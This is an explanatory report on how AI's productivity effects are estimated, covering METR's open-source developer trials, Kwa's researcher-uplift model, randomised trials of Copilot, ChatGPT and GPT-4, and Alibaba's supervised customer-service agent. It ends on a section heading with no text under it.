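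In METR's transcript study, one staff member would have skipped 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding-agent users, includes 44 descriptions of work that people did in the past month only because the agent existed, though one of the 44 people thought the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. The question asked for such work, so the answers show little about how common it is. More usefully, when asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% of respondents named experiments and learning that hadn't yet brought anything tangible. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), based on 331 responses from developers, people also describe leaving lower-priority coding to an agent in the background.

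Work that wouldn't have happened otherwise can still be worth a lot, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The reasoning used for the recipe app implies that the fixes were worth more than the time the engineer spent supervising, but less than four years of an engineer's time, because otherwise someone would have made them. That range is enormous, and customers who kept hitting the errors might put the value near the top. The reasoning also assumes that somebody had weighed up the job beforehand, but people sometimes find out what a job is worth only after it takes little enough effort to try.

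### Eight times as much code

*When AI builds itself* also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real gain.

Kwa treats a researcher's job as two kinds of work, coding and everything else, and assumes that coding used to take half the time and that AI speeds up nothing else. With an elasticity of one, the researcher's total output rises by

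U = M^s = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and s the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa calls U researcher uplift. A value of 2.8 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.8 times as fast at everything.

Nobody knows the true elasticity, but the estimated uplift hardly depends on it. For other values, Kwa combines the formula that Cunningham uses with a second equation, M = g^ε / U^(ε − 1), which links the observed growth in code, M, to the unobserved speedup, g, and the uplift, U. With an elasticity of two, for example, the first equation becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5 and the second g² = 8U. Solving them gives a speedup of 4.8 and an uplift of 2.91.

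| Elasticity | Implied speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Two effects offset each other. If code easily replaces other work, researchers will have shifted much of their time to coding, so a modest speedup is enough for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is of little use without the other work, researchers will have shifted time away from coding, so the speedup must have been very large, and it freed a lot of their time. Kwa finds the top row implausible because it has researchers coding for only about 20 minutes a day. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, which suggests an elasticity below one and an uplift nearer 2.75.

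The amount of code is therefore much more informative than the speedup. If all we knew was that coding had become eight times as fast, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give anything from 2.2 to 4.5. But the stability is partly luck. For elasticities near one, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ s(1 − s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (ε − 1)

The square bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, so the estimate depends little on the elasticity at Anthropic's figure, which happens to be 8. If M were 20, the estimate would be about 18 times as sensitive to the elasticity as it is at 8. The method will therefore work less well if code output keeps growing.

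The estimate is also sensitive to the assumption that coding was half the job. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, but reports substantial uncertainty about it. With an elasticity of one, the uplift would be 1.9 if coding's share of the job were 30%, exactly 2 if it were one third, and 4.3 if it were 70%.

Kwa's own concerns are mostly about the code. AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly, and a version of the model that allows for this gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's experiment in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. But Kwa notes that Anthropic's figure rose from 2.5 times the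 baseline at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 8 times within two quarters, and wordier code can't explain much of that rise.

Another reason is that some of the code people write with agents barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa's model already assumes that each extra piece of code is worth less than the last, so such work lowers the estimate only if researchers produce more of it than is worth their time. They may well do so, because writing code with agents can be fun, and the model, like the three-uplift inequality, assumes that people aim to get the most research done.

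Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above 2. Some colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling for a single researcher plausible but objects to changing an estimate so much because of one metric. Rush roughly estimates that the code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value, which leaves around 2.5 times as much real code. In the simplest version of the model, that is an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months, so the figure can shift when salespeople start coding or occasional contributors stop. With corrections this large, the eightfold figure makes an uplift of 1.5 to 3 believable, but it can't show whether the uplift is above or below 2.

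Even a reliable figure for researcher uplift wouldn't measure the company's gain, because AI research also needs computing power, which agents don't supply. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' effective labour to the power 0.55. Under that rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress only about 1.8 times as fast, and making it twice as fast would take an uplift of 3.5.

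### Where the freed hours go

The value of a time saving also depends on what people do with the time. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of Berkeley's Haas business school, spent eight months studying a 200-person US technology company and held more than 40 interviews. In a Q&A with Laura Counts, Ye explains that employees filled the time with more work, often without being asked. They took on tasks that other people used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and some ran several agents at once. They felt momentum while working, but looking back they felt busier and more stretched.

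If that is typical, some of the extra output comes from extra hours, and anyone who compares one day's work with another's will attribute it to AI. But the research covers one company, has no comparison group, and is still in progress. Not everyone finds agents a strain. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of technical users found that agents raised their cognitive load, and 51% found that agents lowered it.

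Time savings look much smaller across a whole workforce. Suh and Oh found that Korean workers who used AI cut their working time by 3.8% on average, and about half of them saved almost nothing. The correlation between the time a worker saved and the change in that worker's output was 0.008, which is practically zero. Suh and Oh attribute this mainly to workers resting on the job, though workers moving the saved time into Cadillac tasks could produce a similar result. By contrast, more than 80% of the Danish workers in Humlum's study used the time they saved for more work, and under 10% took it as time off, according to the news site Futurism. Humlum asks whether "the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward" is a productive one, which neither survey can answer.

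At home, people seem to spend the time AI saves them on leisure. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied households' internet browsing and found that adopting generative AI substantially increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive online tasks. They infer that AI made those tasks much more efficient. That gain goes to the user and would not appear in any employer's records.

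## What have randomised experiments with AI assistants established?

Most of the time savings described so far rest on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. A randomised experiment replaces the guess with a measurement of people randomly assigned to work without the tool. Most of these experiments have tested assistants. The best-known ones, run in 2022 and 2023, found large gains on short tasks. Later trials in people's ordinary jobs found smaller or less certain gains.

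### Short tasks set by researchers

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Before the second piece, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for that piece. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent similar effort signing up for a tool. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

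On the second piece, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and the group with it took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. Grades rose by 18%. Participants earned bonuses for good grades, so they had a reason to write well.

The 40% time saving is the effect of offering people ChatGPT, which understates the effect of using it. Only 80% of the people with the offer used it, as did between 10% and 20% of those without the offer. If the offer raised use by 65 percentage points and had no effect on people whose use it didn't change, the average saving of 11 minutes came entirely from 65% of the group, who saved about 17 minutes on average (11 / 0.65). This adjustment matters much more in workplace trials, where many people ignore the tool.

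The most famous figure comes from a programming experiment reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed. The other 50 worked without it but could search the internet. The task was complete when the program passed 12 automatic tests. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

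Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so the freelancers had a strong incentive to hurry. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code beyond the tests. Their averages also leave out the 10 people with Copilot and the 15 without it who never finished, so the groups they compare are no longer the ones formed by random assignment. If the slowest programmers gave up, the true time saving was larger, but nobody knows who gave up or why.

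*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls the 55% figure the most-repeated productivity number in the material it covers, and reports that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller gain. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), for example, developers at a company were about 21% faster with AI after adjustment for other factors.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 small tasks about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. The researchers also included a business case that they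 expected the AI to get wrong, in which consultants had to check a spreadsheet against interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, against 60% and 71% in the two groups with GPT-4. The average drop was 19 percentage points, and some wrong answers from AI look credible (MIT Sloan, *What is the jagged AI frontier?*).

Because the researchers picked the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, the 19-point drop doesn't show how often consultants face such tasks. Newer models might well solve the second task. But the result does show that skilled people may do worse with an assistant than alone, without noticing.

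### The same tools in ordinary jobs

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, compares customer-support staff who already had an AI assistant with colleagues still waiting for it over the same period. Their employer introduced the tool in stages, and the order was not random. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, cite the result as a 14% rise in productivity, driven mainly by newer and more junior staff. They name the lack of random assignment as the drawback of such studies. If the tool went first to teams that were about to improve anyway, the 14% includes that improvement.

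Their own paper combines three trials in which a lottery decided which developers could use Copilot, or could use it first. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to buy the tool, and shared the data afterwards. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. The table gives the effect on developers who used Copilot because of the lottery.

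| Company | Developers | Period of the experiment | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

With a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's result is the only one from a single company that is unlikely to be due to chance, and it supplies nearly two thirds of the weight in the combined figure. Reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of the code at Microsoft, but developers' code compiled successfully less often at Accenture.

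Accenture abandoned a fourth trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess which participants had used Copilot. They estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including the trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

Cui and colleagues also estimated the gain without the lottery, using difference-in-differences between adopters and other developers. This method gives 6% overall, compared with 26% from the lottery. At Accenture it gives 53% rather than 18%, and at the manufacturer 2% rather than 54%. The lottery estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain some of these gaps. Still, a company that simply compares its adopters with everyone else could greatly overestimate or underestimate the gain.

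The broadest trial, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered general office work. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, and the software's records showed how they spent their time. Workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, and those given Copilot spent 1.3 hours less. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%.

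The 3.6 hours come from the same kind of division as before, and imply that the lottery turned about 36% of the workers into regular users (1.3 / 3.6). The calculation attributes the whole saving to those regular users, but someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks presumably saved some time too, so 3.6 hours is probably too high. The records also count email time only from the moment a person opens a message. If a worker reads Copilot's summary of the inbox somewhere else, some of the time recorded as saved may have been spent there.

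Time in meetings did not change significantly, although meetings were where people used Copilot most. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's companion paper, meeting time rose significantly at about as many firms as it fell significantly. Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference between email and meetings. People can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues showed no clearer change, though even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

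Regular users gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour. They may also have finished documents faster, particularly those they wrote with colleagues, but they did not produce more of them. The researchers couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so they don't know how people used the extra hours.

### An agent under supervision

In one large trial in August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested an AI agent with 647 customer-service workers for its marketplace Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. For 302 workers, the agent answered customers with standard problems by itself, while the worker watched and could take over. These workers dealt with all other customers as before. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves.

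Chats became 3.2% shorter on average, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back with the same problem. The average reduction was small because only 5.8% of chats were standard. Those became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09, apparently because workers had fewer customers to serve and could concentrate on these chats.

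The researchers also sorted the 11,069 chats that the agent started according to what happened next, and compared each with a similar chat that a person had handled throughout.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Monitoring software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | none detected |
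| Monitoring software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

A person had to take over in 65% of chats, and those chats lasted longer than if a person had handled them from the beginning. This is the time lost by trying the agent first, which the redo formula describes, measured on real customers. The agent still saved time overall because the chats it finished alone were so much shorter. Workers also put less effort into helping customers who were already annoyed, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier in the chat, the damage was smaller. These comparisons rely on matching, because which chats went wrong was not random, so they are weaker evidence than the overall results.

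The 3.2% may badly understate the labour saved, because chat length measures the customer's time and these workers handled about three chats at once. A worker may barely look at a chat while the agent settles a refund. The agent also dates from 2024, and a current one would probably hand fewer chats to workers. The fall in ratings might be harder to fix, because customers gave the agent lower ratings even when it finished the chat alone and they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

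### Do better models bring bigger gains?

Each of these trials tested one tool at one point in time, whereas *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) covered 13 models of different ages and sizes. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly recruited through Prolific, worked with one of the models or with none on tasks such as revising a financial report, analysing a test comparing two web pages and building a project timeline. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

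Across all 13 models, people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Including bonuses, they earned 146% more per minute, though that figure depends on the size of the bonus Merali chose. The 81% gain is hard to reconcile with the average task times Merali reports, which are about 26 minutes for all participants and about 25 for those without AI. A minority who finished very quickly may have pulled up the average pay per minute.

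In Merali's experiment, people took about 8% less time for each year by which a model was newer. On a 25-minute task, that saves two minutes after one year and five and a half after three. The result is barely statistically significant, so the true figure could be close to zero or as high as about 16%. Merali also treated the group without AI as if it had used a model released in November 2022, so some of the 8% may come from having any model at all rather than a newer one. Merali attributes 56% of the progress to greater computing power in training and the rest to better algorithms, but the estimate for computing power is too uncertain to support that split.

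AI helped much more with analytical tasks than with tasks that took several steps in different programs, such as making a timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised total pay by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and by $0.34 on the multi-step ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Progress was also faster on analytical tasks, at 10.7% a year against 4.8%. Merali calls the multi-step tasks "agentic", but the participants had only a chat window and the models couldn't operate any programs. The small gain therefore comes from people carrying out a chatbot's instructions by hand, and doesn't show how much an agent would save on the same tasks.

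Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the experts graded the quality of that work too. The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 and the strongest between 5 and 6. People working with a model scored about 4.3, whichever model they had, so they improved the weakest models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. A score of 5 doubled their pay, which gave them a reason to aim higher, but perhaps many couldn't tell that the model's version was better than their own. If so, experiments with assistants measure how well people use a model as much as how good the model is.

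Merali also projects that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of work that AI affects (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and a predicted productivity gain of 175%. The 17% estimate from Anthropic's data uses the logarithm of the speedup instead, which would reduce Merali's projection to about 11%. Both versions of the projection assume that gains on half-hour tasks for a survey site carry over to whole occupations.

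### Who gains most

In most of the trials, the least skilled or least experienced people gained the most. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the correlation between writers' grades on their first and second pieces was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. With ChatGPT, weak writers' grades rose by one or two points and strong writers' grades stayed the same, while both groups saved about ten minutes.

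Grades in the ChatGPT group probably bunched around the level the model reaches on its own because participants were largely submitting its text. A third of them reported handing in its first answer unchanged. Those who edited it typically spent a few minutes doing so, and their edits did not raise their grades.

Below-average consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment improved on their earlier scores by 43%, and above-average ones by 17%. Part of that gap arises because the same number of points is a larger percentage of a low score, and because people who scored badly through bad luck tend to do better next time with or without AI. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently were more likely to adopt Copilot (82% against 72%) and gained more from it. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced freelancers, but the evidence is weak because only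 70 finished.

One exception, cited by Cui and colleagues, is a study of entrepreneurs by Otis and colleagues (2024), in which the most productive people benefited most. Entrepreneurs have to judge which advice suits their business, and an assistant can't provide that judgment as easily as it can write a press release. The same may be true of agents, and there were hints of this in the small study of Upwork freelancers.

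### How far the results carry

Together, these trials are strong evidence that assistants speed up short, well-defined work that the model can do. Different research groups ran them in different occupations and with different tools, and several registered their plans in advance. It is much harder to say how much an assistant adds to a whole job.

Researchers choose tasks they can explain to strangers and grade consistently. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with an assistant based on GPT-4.1, used a task that supplied all the necessary information and required no knowledge of any industry. Such tasks make the comparison cleaner, but they also favour the assistant. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks called for generic writing, probably ChatGPT's main strength, and did not require precise facts. Two weeks after the experiment, about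 a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products. Dillon and colleagues measured the time spent on documents in real offices and found a far smaller saving than Noy and Zhang's 40%. They couldn't rule out that it was zero.

Most of the trials were also short, partly because people wanted the tool. Microsoft ended its developer experiment early when the control group began asking for Copilot. Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after its 17-day trial. It had done the same earlier in 2024 after testing an assistant on 5,940 newer staff for four weeks, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Trials this short can't show whether people get better at using AI over a year or lose the skills they stop practising. Dillon and colleagues ran their trial for six months,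 and the time saved on email appeared in the first month and lasted.

The experiments measured gains for individuals. If a developer submits 26% more pull requests, colleagues have 26% more of them to review, and a count of pull requests doesn't include the time that takes. Similarly, an assistant that lets one person send longer emails can take up more of the recipients' time. If some recipients are in the control group, their lost time would add to the tool's measured benefit.

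The tools tested are also old. Copilot in 2022 completed lines of code, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models. If Merali's estimate of 8% a year is right, the early trials understate how much time a chatbot can save today. They provide little evidence about agents, which carry out work in the user's place. METR's two trials with software developers tested tools closer to those people now use.

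Selective publication is the hardest of these problems to check. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, employs some of the researchers behind the JavaScript experiment, the three-company study and the office trial, though they did report the lack of change in meetings and the abandoned trial with its negative estimate. Even when everyone is honest, the gains that reach the public will be too large if journals and newspapers favour significant results, especially from small trials. With a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, an estimate must exceed about 20% to be statistically significant. If Copilot's true effect were 10%, most trials of that size would be inconclusive, and any significant gain they found would be at least double the true effect.

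## Why have experiments with coding agents become hard to run?

A randomised trial of a coding agent needs people to do some of their work without it. In early 2025, METR found 16 programmers who were willing to do about half of their tasks without AI, and the trial surprisingly showed that AI slowed them down. In a larger trial that began in August 2025, enough programmers refused to do some or all of their work without AI that METR no longer trusted its estimate of AI's effect.

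### Sixteen programmers and 246 coin flips

For the first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code on average, and the programmers had worked on them for about five years. One of the programmers, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

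Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that searches and edits files and runs commands. They used the agent in 55% of the tasks that allowed AI. They earned $150 an hour, reported their own working time and usually recorded their screens.

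The programmers in METR's study listed their tasks before METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, so AI couldn't change which tasks METR timed. The three-company Copilot study counted pull requests instead, and that count can rise without any extra work if people split the same change into smaller pull requests.

METR expresses the effect as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

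A negative S means that AI saved time. At −50% tasks take half as long, and at +100% they take twice as long. The programmers finished 246 tasks, and S was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The sign is easy to misread because METR's later update uses phrases like "a speedup of -18%" for tasks that took 18% *less* time. Dividing 1 by 1 + S gives the time savings factor, which is 0.84 for +19% and 1.22 for −18%.

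The plain ratio of average times gives +34%, not +19%. By the programmers' own forecasts, the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI use and 0 if not, and S equals e^β − 1, so β was about 0.17. The programmers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced the forecasts, and adjusting for them removes noise without adding bias.

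### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they thought AI had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. The experts who forecast the result were even further off: 34 economists predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut.

The programmers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they had little to check their impression against. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. A tool that makes work slower but easier can still be worth using for the programmer, even if it isn't worth it to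 an employer who pays by the hour.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. One is that the programmers were overconfident about AI. Using it was optional, so they could have stopped if they had noticed that it was wasting their time. The programmers also knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the programmers said that AI did worse in such code. The AI was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to what they accepted. Finally, the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay for compatibility with older versions.

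On the recorded tasks that allowed AI, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. If those tasks were typical, the two together took roughly 15 of the 119 minutes. The researchers caution against putting much weight on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to test each one separately.

### Objections to the first trial

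METR's study had only 16 participants, but it randomised tasks rather than people, so the comparison rests on 246 random assignments. The result hardly changes when the researchers allow for similarities among one person's tasks. Some doubt about chance remains because the confidence interval starts at +2%, close to no effect. The participants, all contributors to famous projects, also aren't representative of programmers, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that they are. They say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

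Perhaps AI slowed the programmers down because they didn't know how to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used chatbots and similar tools. The researchers reply that they gave everyone basic training, that people with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that the slowdown remains after dropping up to each person's first eight AI tasks. In the original data, the only programmer with more than 50 hours on Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed that person down, and the average effect for the two is roughly zero.

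Skill with AI tools may still matter. One participant, Quentin Anthony, advises programmers to start new chats often, choose models for their particular strengths and limit the time they spend using them, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). The trial had only one or two very experienced users, so it can't show how much such habits help.

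The third objection, that the models were old, doesn't undermine the trial as a measurement of early 2025. Most of the work took place in February and March of that year, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best available. But Becker and colleagues warned in the same paper that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects.

They also considered whether heavy AI users had stayed away because joining meant losing AI on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but after the trial one participant said they probably wouldn't join another for that reason.

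### The second trial

The follow-up started in August 2025, when many open-source developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, 143 code repositories and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The design was the same, but METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

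| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but people still announced that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) set out to correct this reading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 18% figure comes from ten people, and METR says the data are only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has improved.

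The estimated gain from AI is lower for the new developers, even though they worked on smaller and younger projects. That is odd if big, old projects were part of the reason for the slowdown in the first trial. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance, or the new developers may have kept more of the work that suits AI out of the trial.

### What developers kept out

METR worries most about which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks they chose themselves. One who did take part compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks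 that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

A coin flip makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't affect which tasks developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes by hand. With an agent, seven would take 110 minutes and three would take 20. The developer keeps those three out of the trial. A second developer also has ten 120-minute tasks and would finish each in 60 minutes with an agent, but declines to take part.

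| Tasks counted | Minutes by hand | Minutes with an agent | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 2,400 | 1,430 | −40% |
| The first developer's ten tasks | 1,200 | 830 | −31% |
| The seven tasks in the trial | 840 | 770 | −8% |

The trial would find −8%, and recruiting a thousand more people like the first developer would only make METR more certain of that figure. METR therefore regards its estimate as a likely lower bound on the true speedup. It says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back tasks, and the share of tasks they held back is unknown.

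Holding back tasks biases the estimate downwards only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. Holding back tasks at random would not bias the estimate.

Without AI, the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the withheld task that takes an agent two. In that case, adding the task back would bring the trial closer to measuring uplift on new tasks, and that uplift overstates the gain in value. Some developers did tell METR that agents had changed the kind of work they attempted. The withheld tasks therefore matter less than they appear to in the table when the question is how much faster AI makes the work people used to do.

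Lower pay probably made this worse. Suppose a developer values an hour at $100 and has a task that takes 18 more hours by hand than with an agent. Being assigned to work without AI would leave the developer $900 better off for those 18 hours at $150 an hour, but $900 worse off at $50. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. But it changed the pay at the same time as the tools changed, so it can't separate the two effects.

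### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip denied them AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can bias the estimate even when every task enters the trial. If four tasks take 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours without AI, the average is 3 hours. If the developer abandons the longest, the average falls to 1 hour 20 minutes, and working without AI looks faster than it is. METR's regression partly corrects for this if the developer forecast 8 hours for the long task, but not if the task turned out to be unexpectedly hard, which is a common reason for giving up. The problem was small in the first trial, where developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, excluding those they deliberately dropped.

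Timing the work has also become harder. Developers told METR that they often did something unrelated while an agent worked on a task. For example, during an agent's 90-minute run, a developer might spend 20 minutes instructing and checking it and 70 minutes fixing another bug by hand. Recording 90 minutes for the agent's task makes AI look slow, but recording 20 leaves out the time lost switching back and forth, which is added to the bug fix instead. If the bug is one of the trial's no-AI tasks, that extra time makes AI look better.

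Timing whole days, as Deng did with METR's transcripts, doesn't work here because a single day contains tasks of both kinds, and there is no fair way to divide the day's time between them.

METR judged these problems to be less severe than the missing developers and tasks. The developers also mentioned that the finished work differed in ways a comparison of times leaves out, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

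### Can statistics recover the missing tasks?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to look for signs of what is missing from the data. Across all the developers, AI cut time by 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. For the developer who gained most, the estimated cut was 25%.

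The comparison of 12% with 5% supports METR's argument because it suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. But the support is weak, since TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the gap, and gives no margin of error for either figure.

TFD then made a rough allowance for selection by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones looked like the most favourable ones in the data:

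- for tasks, the average of 6% and 13% (6% plus the gap of 7 points), or about 9.5%
- for developers, the average of 25% and 32%, or about 28.5%

The midpoint of these is about 19%, and TFD reports 20%. TFD stresses that it deliberately chose inputs that favour a large speedup, and that the result isn't a best guess.

The reweighted estimate may still be too low, because it can't go far beyond what the trial observed. If AI cuts a task from 20 hours to 2, it saves 90% of the time, but if developers hold back most tasks of that kind, reweighting the remaining ones won't reveal them. The estimate may also be too high, since METR thinks that less than half of the tasks are missing. The reweighting is most useful for showing that the true effect could be considerably larger than the modest one measured, but estimating the true effect precisely requires a different study design.

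### Paying more, for less time

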